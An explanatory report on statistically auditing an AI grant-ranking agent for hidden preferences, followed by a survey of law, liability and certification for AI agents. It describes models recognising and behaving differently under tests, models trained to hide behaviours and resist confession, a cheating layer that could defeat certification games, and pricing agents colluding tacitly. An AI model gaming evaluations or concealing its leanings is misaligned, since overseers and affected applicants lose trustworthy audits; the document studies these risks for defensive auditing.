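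These formulas assume that answers are independent, but answers to similar questions are not. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked models six paraphrases of each question and found that the similarity between the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At a factor of three, an auditor would need 1,155 answers to learn as much as from 385 independent ones. Kaplan therefore counts a question and all its paraphrases as one unit.

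### Why one prompt cannot stand for many

Suppose Larch's true rate of choosing the needier project averages 50%, but varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance of a single answer is 0.25. Of this, 0.15², or 0.0225, comes from the wording, and the remaining 0.2275 is sampling noise. With W wordings and k answers to each, the variance of the overall average is

0.0225 ÷ W + 0.2275 ÷ (W × k)

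Asking the same wording again reduces only the sampling noise.

| How the auditor spends 400 answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 400 answers | ±30 points |
| 10 wordings, 40 answers each | ±10 points |
| 40 wordings, 10 answers each | ±7 points |
| 400 wordings, 1 answer each | ±5 points |

An auditor who uses one wording 400 times will learn the rate for that wording precisely, but that rate may be 30 percentage points away from the average across the wordings that staff use. Using 400 different wordings once each gives the best estimate of that average, but without repeats the auditor can't tell a nearly indifferent agent from one whose strong preferences change with the wording. Forty wordings with ten answers each are a reasonable compromise.

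Research on questions with right answers supports spreading attempts across several wordings. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. The reliability score was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower with different wordings, and the difference was significant in 11 of 12 settings. Even five wordings may be too few, because in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models kept producing new answers as the researchers added paraphrases, up to the limit of five. Repeating the same wording still matters, because sampling alone accounted for 10–34% of the variation in creative tasks in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026).

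*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the two sources differently. The researchers ask a question ten times in the same words to measure sampling noise, then ask it in 30 wordings at a temperature of zero to measure the effect of wording. This takes few queries, but a temperature of zero can exaggerate small effects, since a wording that moves a preference from 51% to 49% reverses the answer. They also record sampling noise as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, because a model that always refused would otherwise look perfectly stable. The foundation should likewise count Larch's refusals separately.

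### A worked set of results

The first three rows of this invented table use 40 versions with ten answers each, and the last row uses 1,560 answers for each set of names. The "spread" is the standard deviation of the 40 version averages, in percentage points. The next column shows the spread that remains after removing sampling noise.

| What Larch chose between tied applications | Average | 95% interval | Spread | Due to version | Verdict |
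|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater need over wider reach | 52% | 46% to 58% | 18 | 9 | Pass |
| Established group over new group | 68% | 62% to 74% | 19 | 13 | Fail |
| Urgent benefit over lasting benefit | – | – | 44 | 43 | Unstable, do not report an average |
| One set of names over the other | +3 points | −0.5 to +6.5 points | – | – | Undecided |

In the choice between need and reach, dividing the spread of 18 points by the square root of 40 gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6 points. The whole interval lies between 40% and 60%, so Larch passes.

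Much of that spread is sampling noise. Even if the version made no difference, averages of ten answers would have a variance of 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 10, or 0.0250. The observed variance is 0.18², or 0.0324, which is 0.0074 higher. Dividing this excess by 0.9, to correct for having only ten answers per version, gives a variance of 0.0083, or a standard deviation of about 9 points.

Larch fails on established groups because even the lowest plausible figure, 62%, is above the limit. A new group that ties with an established one wins about one time in three, when it should win half the time.

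The choice between urgent and lasting benefits shows why the auditor must look at individual versions. Larch preferred the urgent project in 49% of its 400 answers. Anyone who treated those answers as independent would calculate an interval of 44% to 54% and pass Larch. But Larch preferred the urgent project 94% of the time in the 19 versions where the staff member asked for advice, and 8% of the time in the 21 where Larch was told to choose. Cook and colleagues found that the role in the prompt split some models' dictator-game offers in much the same way. The foundation had decided beforehand to report no average if the version accounted for more than 20 points of spread.

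The difference between the two sets of names isn't statistically significant, but the auditor can't call it a pass because the true gap could be as large as 6.5 points, above the 5-point limit. If the estimate stayed at 3 points, the auditor would need about 4,800 answers for each set of names to bring the whole interval below the limit.

When one application was better on every criterion, Larch also chose it 98% of the time. Its near-even split between need and reach therefore does not come from choosing at random regardless of the applications' content.

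### Correcting and retesting

The foundation tells Larch not to count past grants in a group's favour, and adjusts the instruction until established groups win only 54% of ties in the original 40 versions. The auditor then tests the instruction on 40 of the hidden versions, where established groups win 63% of ties, with an interval of 57% to 69%, so the verdict is undecided. The share is higher than in the original versions because the staff had fitted the instruction to cases they knew.

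They rewrite it and add two worked examples. On the last 40 hidden versions, established groups win 53% of ties, with an interval of 47% to 59%, and Larch passes. The auditor will need new hidden versions for the next correction.

For choices between urgent and lasting benefits, the foundation replaces freely typed requests with a standard one that tells Larch to choose. Larch's answers become consistent, but it now favours lasting projects 92% of the time, so it fails the test. The foundation can try to correct this preference too, or have software make each request in both forms and choose at random when the answers conflict. After any correction, the auditor has to repeat all the tests, because a correction such as a sentence about past grants might also change how Larch weighs need against reach.

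### Models that recognise a test

These results apply to real applications only if Larch treats test applications the same way. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families. Because the researchers asked directly, these scores are probably an upper limit on how well the models can detect tests. They don't show whether models notice tests unprompted or act differently when they do.

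According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Recognizing a test doesn't always distort the results. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for looking like tests, but among the questions on self-interest, the most test-like ones showed the same amount of change as the rest. But because nearly all the questions looked like tests, this comparison can't show how the models would respond to ordinary requests.

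The foundation can make its tests harder to recognise by using real applications with all their irrelevant detail. It can also compare the audit results with live use. If established groups win 53% of ties in the audit but 70% of ties among real applicants, the audit doesn't reflect how the model behaves in use. Chen and colleagues recommend drawing hidden tests from a very large range of payoffs, descriptions and settings, so that a developer can't prepare for each one. They compare deliberate test detection to a defeat device, software that makes a car run cleaner during an emissions test.

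### Explanations and reasoning

Larch gives a reason for every choice, but an audit that relies on those reasons will tend to find the biases that appear in them. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical models and had an auditing agent look for them. When the agent could use only the models' outputs, its success closely tracked how often the models openly used the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Swapping applicants' names doesn't depend on the stated reasons, but it can detect only differences that the auditor thought to test.

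Whether a model passes can also depend on how much it reasons. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before answering, on medical advice that was partly harmful, then measured how often the model turned down resources or influence that its task didn't require. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful and the model could reason, this rate was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone, a difference that could easily be chance. With reasoning switched off, the rate was 30 points lower.

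In another experiment, the gap shrank from 21 points to 5 when the model was limited to 256 tokens of reasoning. An operator who shortened or disabled reasoning to save money could therefore expose behaviour that the original audit had missed. Kaplan tested two small models and induced the change deliberately, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Tests with single-letter answers, such as Buchanan and Foster's, can't show how an agent would choose after pages of reasoning. If Larch reasons in normal use, the auditor should test it with reasoning on first, then repeat the tests with reasoning off.

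### Interface access and internal access

An auditor who can see inside the model may find changes that its answers don't reveal. In Kaplan's experiment, an internal measure associated with power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way to its final value at a dose of harmful advice where the reasoning model still behaved normally. But training on correct advice alone had moved the same measure about twice as far as the harmful advice then did, without making the model's behaviour worse. An internal change is therefore a reason to investigate, but isn't proof of harm by itself.

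In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the most successful tool, which had a second model write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue.

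Five tools that read or altered the models' internals worked less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to make the audited model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

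Ordinary customers may still be unable to audit as well as developers. The most successful tools required the model to continue raw text, write the user's next message or complete a reply that the investigator had begun, and a commercial chat product may allow none of these. The investigator was also Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of internal evidence. The foundation's task is easier in one respect, because it has already named the trade-offs it measures. The low success rates in AuditBench are a better guide to how often an audit would miss a leaning that nobody thought to look for.

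### Monitoring after release

A model can change while its name stays the same. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The foundation should use a dated version where the supplier offers one, repeat the audit when anything in the envelope changes, and run a smaller check every month regardless.

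The foundation first needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan ran every model twice, and the two runs typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest questions. Results for the same model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers. If the foundation investigated every 3-point change in Larch, it would mostly be investigating noise.

Using the same 40 versions each month removes most of the effect of wording from the comparison. For the choice between need and reach, the standard error of the difference between two months is √(2 × 0.24 ÷ 400), or about 3.5 points. A check has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 10 points (2.8 standard errors). Detecting a change of 5 points with the same probability would take four times as many answers.

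Even if Larch never changed, 12 monthly checks with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 46% chance of at least one alarm. The foundation should therefore repeat any check that raises an alarm before changing anything. When it finds no change, it should report how large a change it could have missed. If the average fell by 1 point, for example, the 90% interval would run from about −7 to +5 points, so the foundation could rule out a change of more than 7 points but not one of 5.

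### What an outside auditor can establish

Chen and colleagues argue that an accredited evaluator can audit behaviour through controlled access to a model, without the developer publishing its code, weights or training data. An outsider could establish how often Larch favours established groups within the envelope, whether its choices depend on how staff phrase the request, and how large an effect applicants' names could have, given the results. The outsider would still need the system prompt, the version number and real applications from the foundation.

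An auditor with access only to the interface can't prove that applicants will get the version that passed the tests. Sending unannounced test cases through the live system would make a substitution harder to hide. The auditor also can't rule out a rare fault. If a fault never appears in 400 independent answers, its true rate could still be about 0.75%. According to Kaplan, distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

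An audit also can't settle whether the target is right. Some applicants may think need should count for more than reach, and the foundation has to answer them whether or not Larch applies the rule faithfully.

Where confidentiality allows, the auditor should publish the individual answers and the calculation so that others can check the estimates. Chen and colleagues report a value of 0.18 for GPT-4o's envy in economic games, citing a 2025 version of the paper by Lu and colleagues. The 2026 version gives 0.035. A reader can't tell from the two estimates alone whether the answers or the calculation changed.

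## Rules, liability and outside oversight

When an AI system gets a fact wrong, the injured person usually knows whom to blame. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. A default preference can do as much damage without a false statement. An agent that settles for $55 after one round, or ranks established groups above new ones, has made no factual claim that a court could check. The injured person must show that somebody owed her a better choice, and whether anybody did depends on whether the system was allocating, negotiating or advising.

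### Allocation: duties to the people affected

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. These include credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, emergency triage, hiring, promotion, dismissal, and public authorities' decisions on essential benefits and services such as healthcare and housing assistance. A European city that ranked homeless households with a language model would probably fall under the Act. The foundation with the grant-ranking agent probably would not, because it is a private body that funds community projects instead of paying benefits to individuals.

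The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance. It must also check its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties resemble the first steps of a preference audit, but the Act doesn't say what the thresholds should be, so a provider could set a poor one, such as one that tolerates a 20-point effect from the order of the files.

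The organisation using the system must appoint competent staff who can override its output and who know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. These staff may catch a badly wrong ranking, but a default preference is harder to notice one case at a time. If two households have similar needs, choosing either looks reasonable, and only a count over hundreds of such pairs would reveal a pattern. The Act also requires the organisation to keep the system's logs for at least six months, so the staff could do that count if they had time.

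None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only with explicit consent, under a specific law or where a contract requires it. If it relies on consent or a contract, it must also let the person contest the result before a human. Having a clerk approve each ranking may not avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily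 on it.

The same court ruled in 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible account of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough. It suggested that an organisation might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a language model, this kind of explanation is more useful than the model's stated reason for its choice, because a tester can check it by changing one fact and running the case again.

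American states disagree about whether AI discrimination must be intentional to be unlawful. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on protected grounds. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that unequal results alone don't prove intent. An applicant harmed by a leaning that nobody chose would therefore have a much better case under the Illinois law. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will instead require businesses that let automated systems replace human judgement on jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare to tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

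Discrimination law mostly covers characteristics such as sex and ethnicity. Someone who loses a flat because her file was presented second in the pair has been treated arbitrarily, but probably not discriminated against in law. If a public body made the decision, her best argument is probably its general duty to treat like cases alike and give reasons. She may have no claim against a private charity.

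### When an agent's deal binds its principal

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) applies Thomas Hobbes's 1651 account of representation to AI agents. In that account, someone who acts for another is an actor, the person who authorises the act is its author, and an agreement the actor makes within that authority binds the author. Modern contract law treats software in much the same way. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed its terms.

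European law treats the agent as a means of expressing its user's will, according to Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* A deal binds the user if the agent had authority to make it and the website followed the rules for online contracts, such as giving her a chance to correct mistakes. If the agent exceeded its authority, the other side generally can't enforce the deal unless she gave them good reason to believe that the agent could agree, which is called apparent authority. French law calls such a delegation a *mandat*. The Civil Code has governed the *mandat* since 1804, as Clubic explains, but its rules are written for a person acting for another, and an AI agent isn't a person.

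These rules protect the bike seller only where she gave precise instructions. If she told the agent to refuse anything under $60 and it accepted $55, she can argue that it had no authority to do so. But she bears the loss if she only told it to get "a good price" and it accepted $55 when waiting would have brought $66, because it did what she authorised. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the question of whether an agent exceeded its mandate by buying its principal a second copy of his own snowboard. It looks hard to argue that it did, because he had given it a general brief and apparently never told it what he already owned.

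Pleading a mistake is unlikely to help her either. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades that software had executed at about 250 times the market price, because the relevant state of mind was that of the programmer who wrote the trading rules, and he hadn't known that the other side would be mistaken. Nobody writes a language model's pricing rule line by line, so this test fits such agents poorly. But a seller who wants to escape a contract over $11 would find it even harder than the traders did.

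Rida points to the supplier's contract and European product-liability law as possible grounds for recovering the money from the company that supplied the agent. The new European directive expressly covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss. That leaves the contract, whose terms the supplier wrote. A marketplace that provided sellers with agents and secretly tuned them for quick sales would be in a weaker position, because it would have put its own interests ahead of those of the sellers it claimed to represent.

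A verifiable mandate would at least reduce disputes about an agent's authority. The EU's updated identity rules, eIDAS 2, create a digital wallet that can hold certified statements. Rida gives the example of a statement that X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y, which a merchant can check online. However, the merchant would also learn how much Y is prepared to pay. For negotiation, the wallet should confirm that a particular offer is within the agent's authority without revealing the limit.

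### The norms that developers write

Contract law can already determine whether a deal is binding, but it lacks a standard for how well an AI agent must represent its principal. Anthropic wrote after Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks for models transacting on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong as a description of contract law.

Anthropic may be trying to write norms for AI agents that negotiate for users. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that the company was consulting law firms. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* summarises the report, which relies on people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic wants to know how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, and is working on what it calls "negotiating norms" for users whose interests conflict.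 It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should trust other AI systems. Another idea is a digitally signed document that records the user's instructions and objectives and the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic declined to comment, and the report doesn't establish that it has adopted any of these ideas.

The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to tell the client about a settlement offer unless the client has already said what to accept or refuse. The same rule would suit the bike seller's agent.

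The model rules require less fairness than Anthropic seems to want. A lawyer may not make a false statement of material fact to the other side, such as inventing a service record for the bike. But according to the commentary, people don't normally take statements about price, or about what a client would settle for, as statements of fact. A lawyer can therefore usually claim that a client won't go below $70 when she would take $40. The rules also impose no general duty to leave the other side with a fair share, so they wouldn't justify splitting the difference without the client's consent.

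Anthropic's published constitution is stricter about honesty. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and should avoid even white lies. A Claude agent that followed these rules could decline to reveal the seller's limit but couldn't lie about it. OpenAI's Model Spec is less direct, because it frames its honesty rule mainly around the user. It also gives text from outside sources no authority by default, so an agent shouldn't treat "accept $20" in a buyer's message as an instruction.

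Both documents help establish whom the agent works for, but neither specifies how quickly the agent should lower its price. A model could comply fully with both and still give away $11 by compromising early. For now, the developer's training determines the concession rate unless the seller sets it herself.

### Advice: deception and loyalty

Consumer law deals most easily with hidden sponsorship. EU law requires businesses that present search results to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a higher ranking. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. An assistant that concealed why it recommended a sponsored flight would be hard to defend under either rule.

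Steering users by their inferred wealth is a harder legal case. EU traders must tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated means. In the experiment by Priyanshu and colleagues, every flight had a fixed price, and the models personalised only which flights they showed. The duty would therefore not apply, even though a wealthy user could pay more, just as she could under personalised pricing. She could still argue that the assistant misled her if she had asked for the cheapest flight. If she had only asked for a flight, she would have to show that leaving out the cheaper ones was itself deceptive.

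Rida argues that the law should keep using an ordinary human consumer as its standard and look at how the tool's design shaped the consumer's choice. She rejects the argument, which a business might make, that someone with an AI assistant is better informed and needs less protection. She also notes that the EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive interfaces that materially impair a free and informed choice. If an assistant's defaults steer the consumer, the case may depend on whether a court regards a recommendation as part of the interface.

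Professional advisers have duties beyond honesty. An American investment adviser is a fiduciary, so it must put its client's interests first and base its advice on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that an investment firm remains responsible for its decisions whether people or AI tools make them, so a bank can't blame a cautious model for a portfolio that doesn't suit the client. These duties apply to businesses that give investment advice for pay, so it is less settled whether they bind a general-purpose assistant that users have connected to their bank accounts.

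Even with a clear fiduciary duty in place, regulators would miss some default preferences. Foltyn and Olsson found that models advised women to hold 1.8 percentage points less in equity funds than men. For any one woman, 58% in shares may be as suitable as 60%, so a regulator reading her file would see nothing wrong and have no reason to compare it with others. The difference shows only in a comparison across many otherwise identical clients.

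### Certifying preferences before deployment

Chen and colleagues propose comparing a model's preferences with those of human subjects before the model reaches the public. An evaluator would estimate the model's preferences by having it play economic games. The developer could then train the model towards a stated utility function, and the evaluator would test the result in simulated markets and institutions. Chen and colleagues also suggest choosing games that match existing legal concerns.

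| Legal concern | Game | What the evaluator would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Two sellers setting prices repeatedly | Whether prices drift towards a monopoly |
| Honesty of a fiduciary | Trust game | Whether the model returns entrusted money as temptation changes |
| Fair distribution | Dictator or ultimatum game | How the split changes with role and the risk of refusal |
| Public administration | Allocation and queueing games | Whether the model applies its rule to everyone alike |

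The resulting certificate would cover only the deployment envelope and would lapse if the model, prompt, tools or domain changed. Chen and colleagues compare certification to a bank stress test, in which regulators require the bank to survive specified bad scenarios but don't need to know what each manager believes.

In the milder version of the proposal, certification would be voluntary. A developer that disclosed information about its reward model (the part of training that scores answers), passed the behavioural tests and documented its simulations would get a safe harbour. It would be presumed not to have been negligent, though an injured person could rebut this with evidence. The stronger version would make insurance compulsory for high-impact systems, on the theory that insurers would demand independent certificates before covering them.

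Suppose an insurer covers a housing system that handles 10,000 applicants a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them. If one in ten of those 200 people wins $20,000, the insurer should expect to pay $400,000. A certified system that made half as many errors would save the insurer $200,000, which justifies a $50,000 audit. But if only one in a hundred wins, the saving falls to $20,000, which is less than the audit costs.

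Harm from a default preference will probably resemble the second case. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they had done worse, and people don't file claims for losses they haven't noticed. Insurance is therefore a better incentive for preventing visible accidents than for correcting a preference that costs many people a few dollars each. For those losses, a regulator would have to require the tests whether or not anyone filed a claim.

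### Do the games predict anything useful?

A model's behaviour in a laboratory game may be a poor guide to how it will sell a bike. Chen and colleagues agree that a profile has to predict behaviour in settings the evaluator didn't use to estimate it, not just summarise past choices. They cite the GPT-4o model they trained as evidence that this is possible. After Kantian training, its score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on part of a social bias test rose from 0.72 to 0.97. They acknowledge that its rate of factual errors didn't improve and that much work on transfer remains.

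Those gains show that the effects of training spread to other tasks, but not that the utility function predicted them, since no weight on Kantian reasoning implies a particular jailbreak score. The function does predict prices in the pricing experiment, and the Kantian agents charged well below its prediction. The results also differ between versions of the research. Chen and colleagues report that the self-interested agents settled at the monopoly price, whereas in the 2026 version by Lu and colleagues they averaged 1.73 under the prompt stressing long-run profit, against a monopoly price of 1.93. A court deciding whether a certificate should protect a developer would want more reliable predictions.

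Testing agents separately may also miss how they behave together. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which language models earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference on its own. He also cites work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pricing agents built on language models set prices above competitive levels without communicating. Small changes in harmless-looking instructions affected how high the prices went. Chen and colleagues include multi-agent simulations in their tests for this reason. The simulations would have to include rival companies' agents, since a certified agent may behave differently with agents it wasn't tested with.

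### Passing the test by recognising it

A firm could add software that recognizes a familiar game and plays it generously. To counter this, Chen and colleagues draw the tests from a huge range of payoffs and descriptions. They also argue that such software would be detectable, because its "fair play" would ignore the payoffs.

Changing the payoffs would expose a crude cheating layer, whose choices stay the same whatever the payoffs are. But GPT-4o ignored the payoffs in many of these games without such a layer, so this behaviour can't distinguish cheating from an ordinary untrained model. A better layer could recognise a game and calculate what the certified utility function recommends for whatever numbers the evaluator chose. New payoffs wouldn't prevent this, so evaluators have to describe the games in ways that look like ordinary work.

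### Who chooses the target

Choosing a utility function decides who gains and who loses, even if it is called a technical parameter, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They say their aim is to give citizens, courts and agencies something they can inspect and dispute, and they don't present Kantian reasoning as the one true morality. In their example, regulators would set up an AI safety board, which might test pricing agents against competitive prices and benefit-allocation agents for equal treatment of different identities. Each domain could have its own profile.

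A published formula is better than an unwritten preference because people can dispute it, though they don't all have an equal voice in the dispute. A tenant can object that need should count for more than the chance of success, but she is unlikely to know how a moral weight of 0.5 would affect her place in the queue. The board should therefore publish worked cases alongside its formulas, showing which of two households would get the flat and why. Comparing a model with average human subjects wouldn't settle such disputes, because people's choices in a dictator game don't show how a city should distribute housing.

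An evaluator should check that an agent representing someone follows that person's stated wishes, not a single approved preference, since some sellers want a quick sale and others want the highest price. Anthropic's researchers have suggested something similar. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that their paper on the book swap compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and notes that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers write that AI agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

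### Narrowing the gap between agents

A certificate could set a minimum standard for agents without making them equally capable. Stronger models got better prices in Project Deal, and companies charge for access to their more capable products. For example, Clubic reports that Meta requires a subscription once users of its Muse agent exceed a free allowance.

Some people may have no agent. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models choosing between comparable products or academic papers tended to favour descriptions written by a language model, and did so more than human evaluators. Someone who writes her own advertisement could therefore lose a sale before any bargaining begins. Platforms may also decide whose agents can enter, and if they admit only their own, buyers can't use an independent one. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's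 shopping agent had improperly accessed customer accounts and posed as a human user, which Perplexity disputes.

Open standards would make it easier for new companies to enter the market. According to Clubic, France's competition authority called in July for open standards in commerce between agents, so that no dominant company could set the rules alone. It also reported companies' fears that agents negotiating prices with one another might collude. Standards would let buyers use any agent they liked, but wouldn't make cheap agents better at bargaining.

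Changing how the market sets prices could reduce the need for negotiating skill. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and considers auctions as one way to allocate resources fairly. Suppose three buyers would pay $70, $60 and $40 for a ruby. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each buyer does best by bidding what the ruby is worth to them. The ruby then sells for $60 whether the seller has a strong agent or a weak one. Without an auction, a weak agent might accept much less, as Haiku did in Project Deal when it sold a ruby for $35.

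An auction needs several bidders, though, and the bike seller may have only one. It also can't make up for a small budget, because a buyer with $40 will lose to one with $70. Where goods are meant to be allocated by need, a public body could give everyone the same number of bidding tokens and forbid people from selling them for cash. Weak agents could still waste those tokens, so the body would have to supply a competent agent or help people bid.

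Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents contributed to can reach someone with the authority to correct it. A marketplace could take the modest steps of keeping a record of each negotiation, disclosing which model represented each side, and letting users ask a human to review a deal. The disclosure matters most, because a seller who doesn't know she had the weaker agent has no reason to ask for a review.
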